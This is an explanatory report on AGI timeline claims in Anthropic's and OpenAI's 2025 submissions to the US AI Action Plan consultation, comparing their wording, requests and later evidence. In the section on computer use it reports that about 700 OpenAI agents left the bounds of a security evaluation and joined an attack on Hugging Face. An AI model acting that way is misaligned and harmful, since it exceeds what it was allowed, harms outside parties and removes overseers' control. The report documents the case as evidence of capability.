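# AGI timeline claims in AI developers' submissions to government consultations

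## How governments consult AI developers, and what counts as a timeline claim

Governments often invite written comments from anyone before they settle policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, often reply. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), Google and Meta. Most of what they write concerns regulation, electricity, computer chips and copyright. Some also tell officials when they expect AI to match or surpass people at most intellectual work, usually in the same letter as a request to the government. The best-documented round of such letters dates from February and March 2025, when the Trump administration asked what should go into its AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025.

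### Requests for information and calls for evidence

In the United States, agencies usually seek early input through a request for information (RFI), a published invitation to send written comments. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, says in *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (2018) that agencies generally use an RFI when they are still deciding whether to act and what general approach to take. Once an agency proposes a rule, it must by law consider the comments it receives before issuing the final version. It has no duty to adopt or answer comments sent in response to an RFI. ACUS did recommend that when an agency proposes a rule after an RFI, it explain how the comments influenced the proposal, but this recommendation doesn't cover the AI Action Plan, which is not a rule.

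The British and European equivalent is the call for evidence. In the UK, two kinds of body issue these calls. One is the select committee, a cross-party group of members of Parliament that scrutinises government. According to the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), a committee publishes its questions, considers every submission, uses the submissions to question witnesses and draft recommendations, and puts most of the evidence on its website permanently. The committee cannot force anyone to act, but it expects the government to respond within two months.

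Ministries issue calls for evidence too. *Calls for evidence*, the UK government's guidance for its own web publishers, separates these from formal consultations, warns that confusing the two could have legal consequences, and lets a ministry post its response on the same page as the call. The *Consultation Principles 2018*, which cover formal consultations, tell UK departments to state how many responses they received, explain how these informed the policy, and publish a response within 12 weeks. In practice, the Consultation Institute found little consistency in the labels and concluded that the government uses the two terms more or less interchangeably.

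The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, has the most elaborate procedure on paper. Under the European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023), a call for evidence stays open for 4 weeks by itself, or 12 weeks where a public questionnaire accompanies it. The Commission publishes the contributions on its "Have Your Say" website and owes no individual reply to any of them. It must, however, summarise all of its consultation activities in a "synopsis report", which should explain how and to what extent it took the views into account. A reader tracing a company's request therefore has an official explanation to start from in Brussels, and sometimes in London. An American RFI guarantees none. (The Commission may since have changed these rules: EU Transition Pathways, an EU information site, reported that it was collecting views until 4 February 2026 for a new communication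 on better regulation.)

### Why a submission differs from an interview

A submission is the written reply that a company files with the government, not a blog post about that reply. The company is responsible for what its submission says. Chief executives of AI companies also talk about when AGI will arrive in interviews and podcasts, but there they answer whatever the host asks and speak partly for themselves. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) records that OpenAI's letter of 13 March 2025, for example, went to the White House under the name of Christopher Lehane, the company's vice president for global affairs.

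The readers are also different, since they are officials or legislators who have a decision to make and ask for proposals. Under the Commons guidance, contributors should set out the actions they want the government to take and explain why these would help. Forecasts therefore appear alongside requests. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper critical of this pattern, notes how directly companies link geopolitical rivalry to domestic policy choices. In one of its examples, Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to AI deployment and warned that failing to meet the industry's energy needs would endanger American technological leadership.

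None of this makes a date in a submission more accurate than one in an interview. Deliberately misleading a Commons committee can amount to contempt of the House, but a failed forecast is a lie only if the company disbelieved it at the time, which would be very hard to prove. Companies also don't document their claims especially well. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,664 substantive comments on 40 US government notices about AI. Comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. About half of the business comments cited the filer's own work at least once. A timeline claim may therefore have little support beyond the authority of the company making it.

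Tran and colleagues describe the comments as showing what industry is "willing to put down on paper". That seems the right way to read a date in a submission, which is good evidence of what a company wanted officials to believe but weaker evidence of what its researchers expected.

### The 2025 consultation on the US AI Action Plan

On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order required his assistant for science and technology, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to draft an action plan within 180 days, by 22 July (Federal Register, 2025). It also set the plan's aim, "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", before anyone outside the government had commented.

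The invitation followed on 6 February, when the National Science Foundation published its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and NITRD, the office that coordinates federal research on computing. Responses were due by 15 March. Each person or institution could send one response of at most 15 pages, which had to name the filer and include a statement approving its public release and allowing the government to reuse its contents "without attribution". OSTP said it would take the comments "into consideration" but did not promise to reply.

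OSTP asked for the "highest priority policy actions" that the plan should contain. It suggested twenty topics, including chips, data centers, energy, cybersecurity, risks, technical standards, procurement and export controls, and let respondents raise any other relevant AI policy topic. The list did not include AGI or the timing of future capabilities, so any company that gave a date volunteered it, using part of its 15 pages, and leaving one out did not mean avoiding a question.

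*How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) put the number of replies at over 8,000 on 25 March, before the administration had released any. A week later Tech Brew (2025), a technology newsletter, reported nearly 9,000 and noted that many filers had published their own letters. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, released in April, holds 10,068 responses. The office received more than that, but first removed duplicates and submissions that did not respond to the request. It also worked to remove proprietary, copyrighted and sensitive personal material, so a company's own copy of its letter is worth checking against the official one. The deadline for comments came 37 days after the notice, a little over five weeks, although the White House announcement describes a "seven-week span".

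*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School analysis of the responses (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), found broad private-sector support for American leadership and light regulation, but called the sector "far from monolithic".

### AGI, powerful AI and the forms of a timeline claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Each company defines it differently, so two companies that name the same year may be predicting different things. Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", which roughly means systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for hours, days or weeks. Taken literally, this is a higher bar than AGI, so predicting powerful AI by a given year is bolder than predicting AGI by the same year. For example, a system that performed like a competent professional in every office job would count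 as AGI under the general definition but fall well short of a Nobel laureate.

A timeline claim is any statement in a submission about when AGI, powerful AI or a comparable capability will or could arrive. Such claims take several forms, and a company risks much more by making some than others. The comparison should also include submissions with no timeline claim. All the examples in the table are invented.

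| Form | Invented example | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast | "AI will match human experts in most fields by the end of 2031." | 2031 ends and no such system exists |
| Dated possibility | "Such systems could arrive as soon as 2030." | Strictly, only an arrival before 2030 |
| Nearness without a date | "AGI is close, and government must prepare now." | No particular event |
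| Date for a rival country | "Without tighter export controls, China will have human-level AI by 2032." | Controls stay as they are, 2032 ends, and China has no such system |
| Trend without an endpoint | "The length of task our models can complete doubles every year." | Measurements that show slower growth |
| Silence | A letter on chips, power and copyright that never mentions future capability | There is no claim to test |

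The difference between "will" and "could as soon as" is large but easy to lose in a summary. A company that says AGI could arrive as soon as a given year gives officials a date to plan around but commits itself to almost nothing, because the statement stays true if AGI arrives later or never. When a company gives a date for a rival country, it usually attaches a condition, which tends to be the policy the company wants. When a company describes a trend, readers can extend it to reach a date, but the company has not stated that date and can disown it.

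Many dates in submissions are not timeline claims. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, collected extracts from the 2025 replies, including two from Anthropic that contain such dates. In one, the company proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027, which is a policy goal. In the other, it anticipated that 2025 would likely mark the start of more visible, large-scale economic effects from AI. This is a forecast, but it could come true with systems far below human level. A submission that omits AGI also doesn't show that the company has made no timeline claims, since its chief executive may predict AGI in a speech the same week.

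### Grading what became of a request

A policy request is a specific government action that a company asks for in its submission, such as creating a federal laboratory to test frontier models before release. Each request receives one of four grades, based on how the government treated it in its final document.

- **Adopted:** the government commits itself to the action in substance, whatever the wording. It directs a department to set up the laboratory.
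- **Adopted in part:** the government takes up a narrower or weaker version. It orders a study of the idea, or tests only the models that it buys itself.
- **Absent:** the final document contains nothing on the matter.
- **Contradicted:** the government commits itself to the reverse, for instance by ending federal testing of models.

The grades apply to what a government wrote, and a department may later fail to carry it out. "Absent" is the least informative of the four grades because it applies whether officials considered a request and rejected it or never read it.

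### Why a match does not prove influence

If the White House announced a policy in July 2025 that a company had requested in March, the company may have influenced the decision, or the administration may have wanted the same thing all along. The administration had declared its aim in January, and the February notice added that the plan should keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private AI innovation. Companies could read both before writing their submissions, and had good reason to ask for what the government already seemed inclined to give. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, found that the plan went further on permits for data centers and chip factories than the commenters had suggested, so their requests cannot fully explain that part of the plan.

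Many respondents also asked for the same things. Just Security found that OpenAI, Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, all favored preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others pressed for more energy and infrastructure. When officials adopt a request that several filers made, we cannot tell which of them, if any, the officials listened to, and the clause on reuse "without attribution" meant that the drafters did not have to record this. Companies can also use other channels, and Tran and colleagues list media work, lobbying and testimony to Congress as ones where the AI industry has an enormous advantage over other groups.

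Research on federal rulemaking partly supports this caution. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the principle that a rule's agreement with one group's preferences does not by itself prove capture, in which regulation is bent to serve the regulated. They also report Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, according to Love, to build a record that would stand up in court. But Yackee and colleagues found that agencies do respond to comments and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules, which is a reason not to assume that submissions achieve nothing. All of these studies concern rulemaking, where agencies have a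 legal duty to consider comments, so their findings may not apply well to a White House plan.

Better evidence of influence would be a request that only one company made, that the government had not already signalled, and that reappeared in the final document in recognisable detail. An official's account of where the idea came from would be better still. Crediting the timeline claim requires further evidence, because officials could accept a proposal for more power stations while ignoring the prediction that accompanied it. One can check this by comparing companies that made the same request with and without a timeline claim. If the government adopted a measure that some companies had justified by the approach of AGI and others had requested without mentioning it, the timeline claim may have added nothing.

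## Anthropic's 2025 submission and its date of late 2026 or 2027

Anthropic replied to the White House's invitation on 6 March 2025, nine days before the deadline. In a ten-page letter to OSTP, Anthropic (2025) made requests on subjects from chip exports to Census surveys and volunteered a date for what it calls powerful AI. Its website announcement, published the same day, gives a slightly different date for powerful AI.

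### How Anthropic worded the date

Where the letter defines powerful AI, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the web page, it wrote that it expected them to emerge in "late 2026 or early 2027". On the letter's first page, before the definition, it told OSTP that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends on 20 January 2029.

| Place | Wording | Form of claim | End date |
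|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, definition | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Dated possibility | 31 December 2027 for the period named, though a later arrival would not contradict it |
| Web page | "we expect", "late 2026 or early 2027" | Dated forecast | 30 April 2027, or 30 June on a generous reading |
| Letter, introduction | "will be built during this Administration" | Dated forecast | 20 January 2029 |

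If powerful AI arrives in October 2027, the web page will have been wrong and both statements in the letter right.

The two readings of "early 2027" come from *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in late 2025. Redwood also estimated the probabilities implied by Anthropic's wording. It thought "we expect" suggested more than 50%, "could" perhaps more than 25%, and the sentence about the Administration perhaps 80% by January 2029. These are guesses, because Anthropic gave no probabilities, but the gap between the first two is wide for statements that one company published on the same day.

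Even careful readers confuse the web page with the letter. Redwood, for example, presents the web page's sentence in its main text as what Anthropic told OSTP, and explains only in a footnote that the letter is weaker. The letter is the relevant source for judging what officials received.

In asking for government testing, Anthropic gave another time frame, which few people quote. It anticipated "dramatic capability advancements" over "the next 2-4 years", or between March 2027 and March 2029, but didn't say that these would amount to powerful AI. The letter's conclusion returned to the Administration's term as the time frame but changed the wording again, stating a belief that "extremely powerful AI technology" would be developed by then. Anthropic could have been more consistent if it wanted officials to plan around one date.

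### The essay behind the date

Both the letter and the web page refer readers to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The web page also attributes the forecast to the essay, with the words "As our CEO Dario Amodei writes", but the essay doesn't make that forecast. Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and added in the same sentence that "there are also ways it could take much longer". He described its timing as a question of "when (or if)". The Decoder's news report on the essay, *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*, concluded that he was effectively admitting to having no clear timeline.

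Anthropic told OSTP that the essay explored "these developments and their implications more thoroughly". It does explore the implications more thoroughly, but it doesn't argue for a date either. Amodei called the timing a huge topic that deserved an essay of its own, and assumed powerful AI would come reasonably soon so that he could discuss the five to ten years afterwards. In his definition of powerful AI, 2027 appears only as the approximate year when computing clusters should be large enough to run millions of copies of a model.

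Amodei did give the range of 2026 to 2027 elsewhere. In his online notes, Glenn Lockwood traces it to other remarks by Amodei and to a January 2025 post on export controls and DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. So the letter reflected what the chief executive was saying in public at the time, even though it cited the wrong text.

Anthropic gave little support for the date in either document. In the letter, it based the date on "current research trajectories" without showing a trend or a calculation. On the web page, it cited its newest products, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the programming tool Claude Code, as further evidence that powerful AI would arrive soon. Five of the letter's seven footnotes cite writing by Anthropic or Amodei. Tran and colleagues found that businesses often cite themselves in comments on AI, but this letter does so especially heavily.

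Amodei has since restated the forecast in softer terms. In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) used the same idea of powerful AI and wrote that it could be "as little as 1–2 years away" but also "considerably further out". One to two years from that month is January 2027 to January 2028, which is close to the letter's range and later than the web page's.

### What Anthropic meant by powerful AI

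Anthropic gave OSTP four properties that a powerful AI system will have:

- It matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
- It can use every interface available to a person doing digital work, which covers text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet.
- It can reason through complex tasks by itself for hours, days or even weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to, like a highly capable employee.
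- It can act on the physical world by controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

The list is a shortened version of Amodei's, which has six properties and sets a higher bar. Amodei's system is "smarter than" a Nobel laureate and performs every task on a computer with more skill than the most capable humans. The system in Anthropic's letter only has to match a laureate and be able to navigate a computer's interfaces. The letter also omits two of Amodei's properties: that the system runs as millions of copies, each thinking and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that the copies can work separately or together.

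Anthropic nevertheless kept his summary of the essay's full definition, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". That phrase makes little sense without the copies, since a single system with the four properties would be one genius. The letter's definition therefore falls short of the phrase. A system could meet it well before meeting the essay's definition, which affects any later verdict on the prediction.

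Some of the terms are also hard to test. Redwood pointed out that "hours, days, or weeks" might mean either how long the AI works or how long a person would need for the same task. The two can differ greatly, because a system that works 30 times faster than a person finishes a month of human work in a day.

### The requests, and which of them need the date

Anthropic's web page sorts the requests into six areas: security testing, export controls, laboratory security, energy, government adoption and economic monitoring. After the White House released its plan, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* claimed that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the letter, which a later section discusses. One way to test how much the requests depend on the date is to suppose that powerful AI will not arrive until 2040 and see what remains of the case for each.

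Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, and to build on the agreements it had signed with AI companies. It wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop national security tests with defence and intelligence agencies, on classified computers where necessary. It also wanted a team of government experts to examine systems already in use. Most of these requests would still be justified if powerful AI arrived in 2040, because Anthropic based them on models that existed in March 2025. Its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown "concerning improvements" in supporting parts of biological weapons development. DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of the questions Anthropic asked it about biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was plain.

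Anthropic believed the law should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed such risks, but it wanted the government to build the capacity to gather that evidence first. With powerful AI possibly 21 months away, this left little time to pass such a law. In a later policy essay, Amodei complained that early government actions on AI were at least a year out of step with AI's progress. Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models alongside the essay.

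Anthropic asked for export controls on the H20, a chip that was designed for sale to China and that US export rules then allowed. The H20 is weaker than Nvidia's H100 for the initial training of a model but very good at generating text. Anthropic explained that a chip that generates text quickly also helps to train advanced models, because in reinforcement learning a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed.

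The early date strengthens the case for export controls. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, the controls need to hold for only two years to preserve an American lead when Anthropic thinks it matters most. If it arrives in 2040, China has fifteen years to build its own chip industry, and the controls give it a reason to do so. A distant date makes the case for controlling the H20 much more debatable, though slowing a rival's military use of AI may still be worth doing.

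Anthropic's narrower request was to lower the 1,700-chip threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 regulation that sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips. The rule let buyers in the middle tier order fewer than 1,700 H100s without a licence review. An order of that size cost about $40 million and did not count against the rule's caps, whoever placed it. Thirty orders just under the limit would total more than 50,000 chips, the size of data center for which Anthropic wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US government first. Anthropic proposed no figure for the new threshold, leaving that to the four members of the committee that reviews buyers. It also asked for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, and for restrictions on exporting certain model weights, the numbers that a trained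 model consists of. The arguments about smuggling and enforcement would hold under any timeline, provided that one accepts the controls themselves.

To improve laboratory security, Anthropic wanted threat information shared between AI companies and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances for industry staff, and new NIST standards for protecting the computers that train and run models. It also suggested using federal purchasing to reward companies with better security. Its main argument was that individual AI systems were already worth billions of dollars, and that a thief who took one would get the benefit of chips that export controls had denied to his country. This argument doesn't depend on the predicted date of late 2026 or 2027, though that date makes it more urgent.

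Anthropic proposed that the government identify "every instance" in which its employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to that work. It suggested starting with tax processing, veterans' health care and Social Security backlogs, and asked for a working group to recommend faster purchasing rules. None of this requires powerful AI. The forecast is even slightly at odds with the proposal, because an inventory of every office task, designed around the assistants of 2025, might be out of date by the time powerful AI arrived.

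**Economic monitoring.** Anthropic wanted the Census Bureau to ask people and businesses in more detail how they use AI, and the White House to work with Congress and the agencies to examine how AI might change the national tax base. It tied this directly to the "country of geniuses", which it said would fundamentally transform the economy. Better statistics would be useful even if the forecast were wrong, but studying the tax base in 2025 makes much more sense if large changes are near. The forecast seems to strengthen the case for this request and the H20 controls more than for the others.

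### From five gigawatts to fifty

Only the energy request has its own deadline. Anthropic projected that by 2027, training a single frontier model would require networked computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. It extended this estimate to "all leading AI developers" and concluded that the country would have to add tens of gigawatts within three years. On that basis, it proposed a target of 50 additional gigawatts by 2027.

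Anthropic did not give enough figures to show how it reached its target of 50 gigawatts. That much power would run ten clusters of the projected size, but Anthropic never said how many developers it was counting. It said that running finished models for customers would take substantial power on top of training, but did not say how much. If five developers each trained one model at a time, training would take 25 gigawatts and leave 25 for customers. That split is plausible, but other assumptions would give a total of 30 gigawatts or 80.

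The deadline is also earlier than Anthropic's estimate of when the power would be needed, which was three years from the date of the letter, or March 2028. Reaching the target by the end of 2027 would have meant adding about 1.5 gigawatts a month from the day Anthropic filed. Reaching it by the beginning of 2027 would have meant adding about 2.3 gigawatts a month. To help meet the target, Anthropic asked for faster permits and transmission approvals, existing federal funds, and the use of federal land for power plants and data centers built side by side.

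*Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, Covarrubias's (2025) summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, put 50 gigawatts at about 4% of US grid capacity. A commenter noted that data centers can run continuously and compared the 50 gigawatts with average US consumption instead, which is about 500 gigawatts, to get about 10%. Both figures can be right, since a grid needs far more capacity than it uses on average, but 10% is more informative for an industry that runs its machines day and night.

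This request depends on when developers build five-gigawatt training clusters. Developers building clusters that large would want the electricity even if powerful AI were still decades away. If better algorithms produced powerful AI on smaller machines, much of the power for training would be unnecessary. The projected date for the clusters looks early. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* described the training systems of 2026 as gigawatt-scale and expected Anthropic to have about one gigawatt of Google's AI chips late that year. Going from there to five gigawatts for one model during 2027 would be a very large jump.

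Anthropic also put no conditions on how companies should generate the power. One critic in the forum thread called this "really bad" because the plants would have to be built before any AI able to help with climate change. The reader who had worked out the 10% figure estimated that the new supply would add about 2.5% to US emissions and 0.35% to the world's if it were as clean as the existing grid. Someone else suggested that Anthropic knew its audience, and that even a basic remark about climate could have stopped the Trump administration from listening to it on AI safety and security.

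### What the letter left out

When a bot copied Anthropic's announcement to LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI risk, one commenter was disappointed to find "nothing about accident/systematic risks". Everything in the announcement concerned people misusing AI or the race with China. The commenter wanted Anthropic to tell the government that AI could do great harm even if nobody used it maliciously, and that preventing this would require changes to what companies build, just as cars need seatbelts and perhaps a speed limit.

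The full letter supports the complaint. Anthropic mentioned neither extinction nor the possibility of people losing control of AI systems. It came closest in the last item of its list on laboratory security, where it asked for a study of what might be needed "to ensure sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that act largely by themselves. The surrounding text is about theft and foreign adversaries, so an official could easily have read "control" as keeping unauthorized people from getting the models.

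The letter used only ten of the fifteen pages allowed, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission, and OSTP's list of suggested topics included risks. Another respondent, Davis (2025), warned OSTP of "a serious risk of humans losing control of our own creations" and cited a 2023 statement, signed by Amodei among others, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Anthropic's staff have continued to warn of such risks in public. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quotes the Anthropic engineer Samuel Marks as saying that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees generally worry more.

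In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin generalized this contrast, alleging that Anthropic discusses alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) in public but tells government officials little more about existential risk than OpenAI's lobbyists do. He cited no meetings or records, and invited readers to ask the company's staff. The March letter fits his description, but a single document can't show what Anthropic said to officials in person.

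Some points count against the criticism. The LessWrong commenter suspected that "testing for national security capabilities" was partly code for letting some government researchers continue to work on alignment, but insisted that this wasn't enough. A testing institute with good staff and classified computers could look for signs that a model was escaping control, whatever reason Congress had been given for funding it. Anthropic also asked that companies share more about how they develop and test their models, which would help with accidents as well as misuse. On the web page, the company said it aimed to balance enabling innovation with mitigating serious risks.

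The defence of the submission's silence on climate also applies to its silence on extinction. An administration that had just announced its wish for global AI dominance might have stopped reading at the word "extinction" and missed Anthropic's useful proposals. This is a reasonable guess about tactics, but it comes from forum readers, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed it.

However, if Anthropic chose which risks to mention according to what the administration would tolerate, it may have chosen how to present the date in the same way. "During this Administration" is the period that would interest the President's staff. Anthropic also gave officials an incomplete basis for a decision. It told them that systems as capable as Nobel laureates might be less than two years away, and that the country should supply 50 gigawatts of power and put AI into every federal office, but it did not mention that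 its chief executive had signed a statement ranking the danger from such systems with nuclear war. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 Amodei was calling powerful AI possibly "the single most serious national security threat" in a century, much stronger language than anything in the letter.

### The forecast in December 2026

"Late 2026" is nearly over, but none of the forecast's three end dates has passed, so no version of it has failed yet. Statements from the last few months still put powerful AI in the future. In September, Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* that Amodei and Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, both thought something terrifying could happen within months. In an interview covered by People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*, Tao Lin, who works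 on safeguards for Claude, said he expected "broadly superhuman AI" at about the end of 2027, but stressed that this was his personal forecast. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, from December, reported that many chief executives had suggested AGI was already here, but added that such talk might be premature.

The four properties have not advanced evenly.

**Intellect.** The evidence is strongest in mathematics. Amodei's essay gave proving unsolved theorems as an example of what he meant, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) released 722 manuscripts produced by an unpublished model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, but even if many of those are wrong, the work looks at or near the level Anthropic described.

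But the definition covers most disciplines, and success in mathematics may not carry over to fields where answers can't be checked mechanically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle anything, but they suggest that the agents' judgement about what makes a good result still lagged behind their technical skill.

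**Computer use.** Current systems can clearly operate computers, so they come close to meeting the letter's undemanding description. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after leaving the bounds of a security evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, documented the episode. It shows that agents can act on the internet on a large scale, but not that they can handle every program, video call or form that comes up in office work.

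*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that, on a test of unfamiliar interactive environments, OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. People can solve all of the environments. Whether the property holds may therefore depend on how much help from surrounding software is allowed.

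**Length of autonomous tasks.** METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Amodei's January essay cited METR's estimate of about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) then estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but cautioned that it can't measure reliably beyond 16 hours with its current tasks.

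This result bears on the most detailed argument against Anthropic's date, which came from Redwood Research. Redwood had given powerful AI by early 2027 a probability of about 6%, mainly because METR's trend implied a time horizon of only 16 hours by the end of 2026. A model reached that level in March, about nine months early. Redwood had also sketched the progress that would be needed for Anthropic to be right, which included AI usually succeeding, by March 2026, at engineering tasks that take a company's own engineer a day. As a rule of thumb, Redwood halved METR's figure to convert from test problems to real work inside a company. Half of 16 hours is one working day, so on this measure progress in the spring roughly matched the path to powerful AI by early 2027.

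The later markers were much more demanding. AI was expected to usually succeed at two-week tasks by June and at tasks of many months by September, and to automate research engineering almost completely by December. No published measurement shows that AI has reached these markers. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, expected that if the trend held, AI could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. AI seems to meet the "hours" part of the definition with some supervision, but the "weeks" part is still a forecast.

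The evidence on controlling physical equipment is the thinnest. Anthropic announced in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, but a research group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Even if Anthropic's account is correct, helping to find an enzyme system is different from running the instruments, robots and manufacturing tools listed in the letter.

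Redwood proposed a stricter overall test than these properties, namely whether AI can do nearly all of the research that improves AI. It would count the forecast as clearly false if AI obviously could not do this, or automate most other remote professional work, by the start of July 2027. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they deserve some suspicion. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that an outside group said Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

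Going from 26% in August to nearly everything by the following April or June would be a remarkable change, and the remaining work is probably the hardest to automate. The web page's forecast therefore looks likely to be wrong, though Redwood's 6% now seems too low. Arrival during 2027 seems more plausible. Lin's estimate falls at the very end of that year, which is also when the range in Anthropic's letter ends.

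## OpenAI's 2025 submission, which calls AGI near but gives no date

OpenAI replied to OSTP on 13 March 2025, a week after Anthropic and two days before the deadline, and filled all fifteen pages allowed. The first five pages are a letter in which Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, makes the general case. The other ten contain requests in five chapters. The letter is at least as urgent as Anthropic's, but it gives no date for when OpenAI expected AGI.

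### AGI without a date, and 2030 for China

Lehane used the term AGI four times, all in the first three pages and never in the chapters of requests. He wrote first that America's AI sector "approaches" AGI, and then that "we approach AGI". The third use concerns people's freedom to benefit from AGI, and in the fourth he predicted that it would create "a flywheel of more freedom", productivity and prosperity. He neither defined AGI nor indicated how far off it was, so no particular event could show his claim that it is near to be wrong.

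The submission mentions 2030 twice, both times as a goal of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). On the first page the party is "determined to overtake us by 2030", and on the third it is "determined to become the global leader by 2030". Both phrases describe a rival's intention rather than a forecast, and they could be true even if the rival failed. China could also overtake the United States without anyone having built AGI, for instance by getting more of the world to use the kind of AI that existed in 2025. Lehane cited no source for the 2030 goal, although he footnoted surveys of American parents' views on their children's finances and AI skills.

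One sentence in the letter's opening paragraph mentions both the approach of AGI and China's 2030 deadline. An official reading quickly could easily conclude that OpenAI expected AGI by about 2030, which the company never wrote. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the deadline would fall under a later administration.

OpenAI (2025) announced the submission on its website the same day, and much of the text is identical, but the two documents define "freedom of intelligence" differently. In the letter, it means the freedom to access and benefit from "AGI". On the web page, as it stood in June 2026, it means the freedom to access and benefit from "AI as it advances". The letter's wording presupposes that AGI will exist, while the web page's would make sense even if AI improved only slightly. The web page contains neither the term AGI nor the year 2030.

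OpenAI may have edited the page after March 2025, and one changed phrase could be accidental. But if the page's wording is original, OpenAI made its stronger claim to officials and its weaker one to the public, the reverse of what Anthropic did.

### What Altman was saying about dates

Although the submission gives no date, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a timeframe in a Bloomberg interview published in January 2025. He said that AGI would "probably get developed" during Trump's term, as TIME reported. He also called AGI "a very sloppy term", and Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, reported that he admitted to moving the goalposts for what it means.

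Altman had told Trump much the same thing in private. In a New York Times story that The Japan Times (2025) also carried, Kang and Metz cited three people familiar with a 25-minute phone call between the two men a few days before the inauguration. According to these people, Altman said the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's administration, the same period Anthropic gave OSTP in March. He presented a $100 billion deal to build data centers as the way to get there before Chinese competitors. So Trump had heard a timeframe from OpenAI before his staff invited comments, and the lack of a date in the letter doesn't mean that the company had no view.

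Altman's other statements that winter varied in confidence. In "Reflections", a blog post from early January, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Nolan (2025) reported that on 20 January he was trying to calm rumours that the company had already secretly achieved AGI. In "Three Observations", posted on 9 February, he wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and that in 2035 anyone should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as all of humanity had in 2025.

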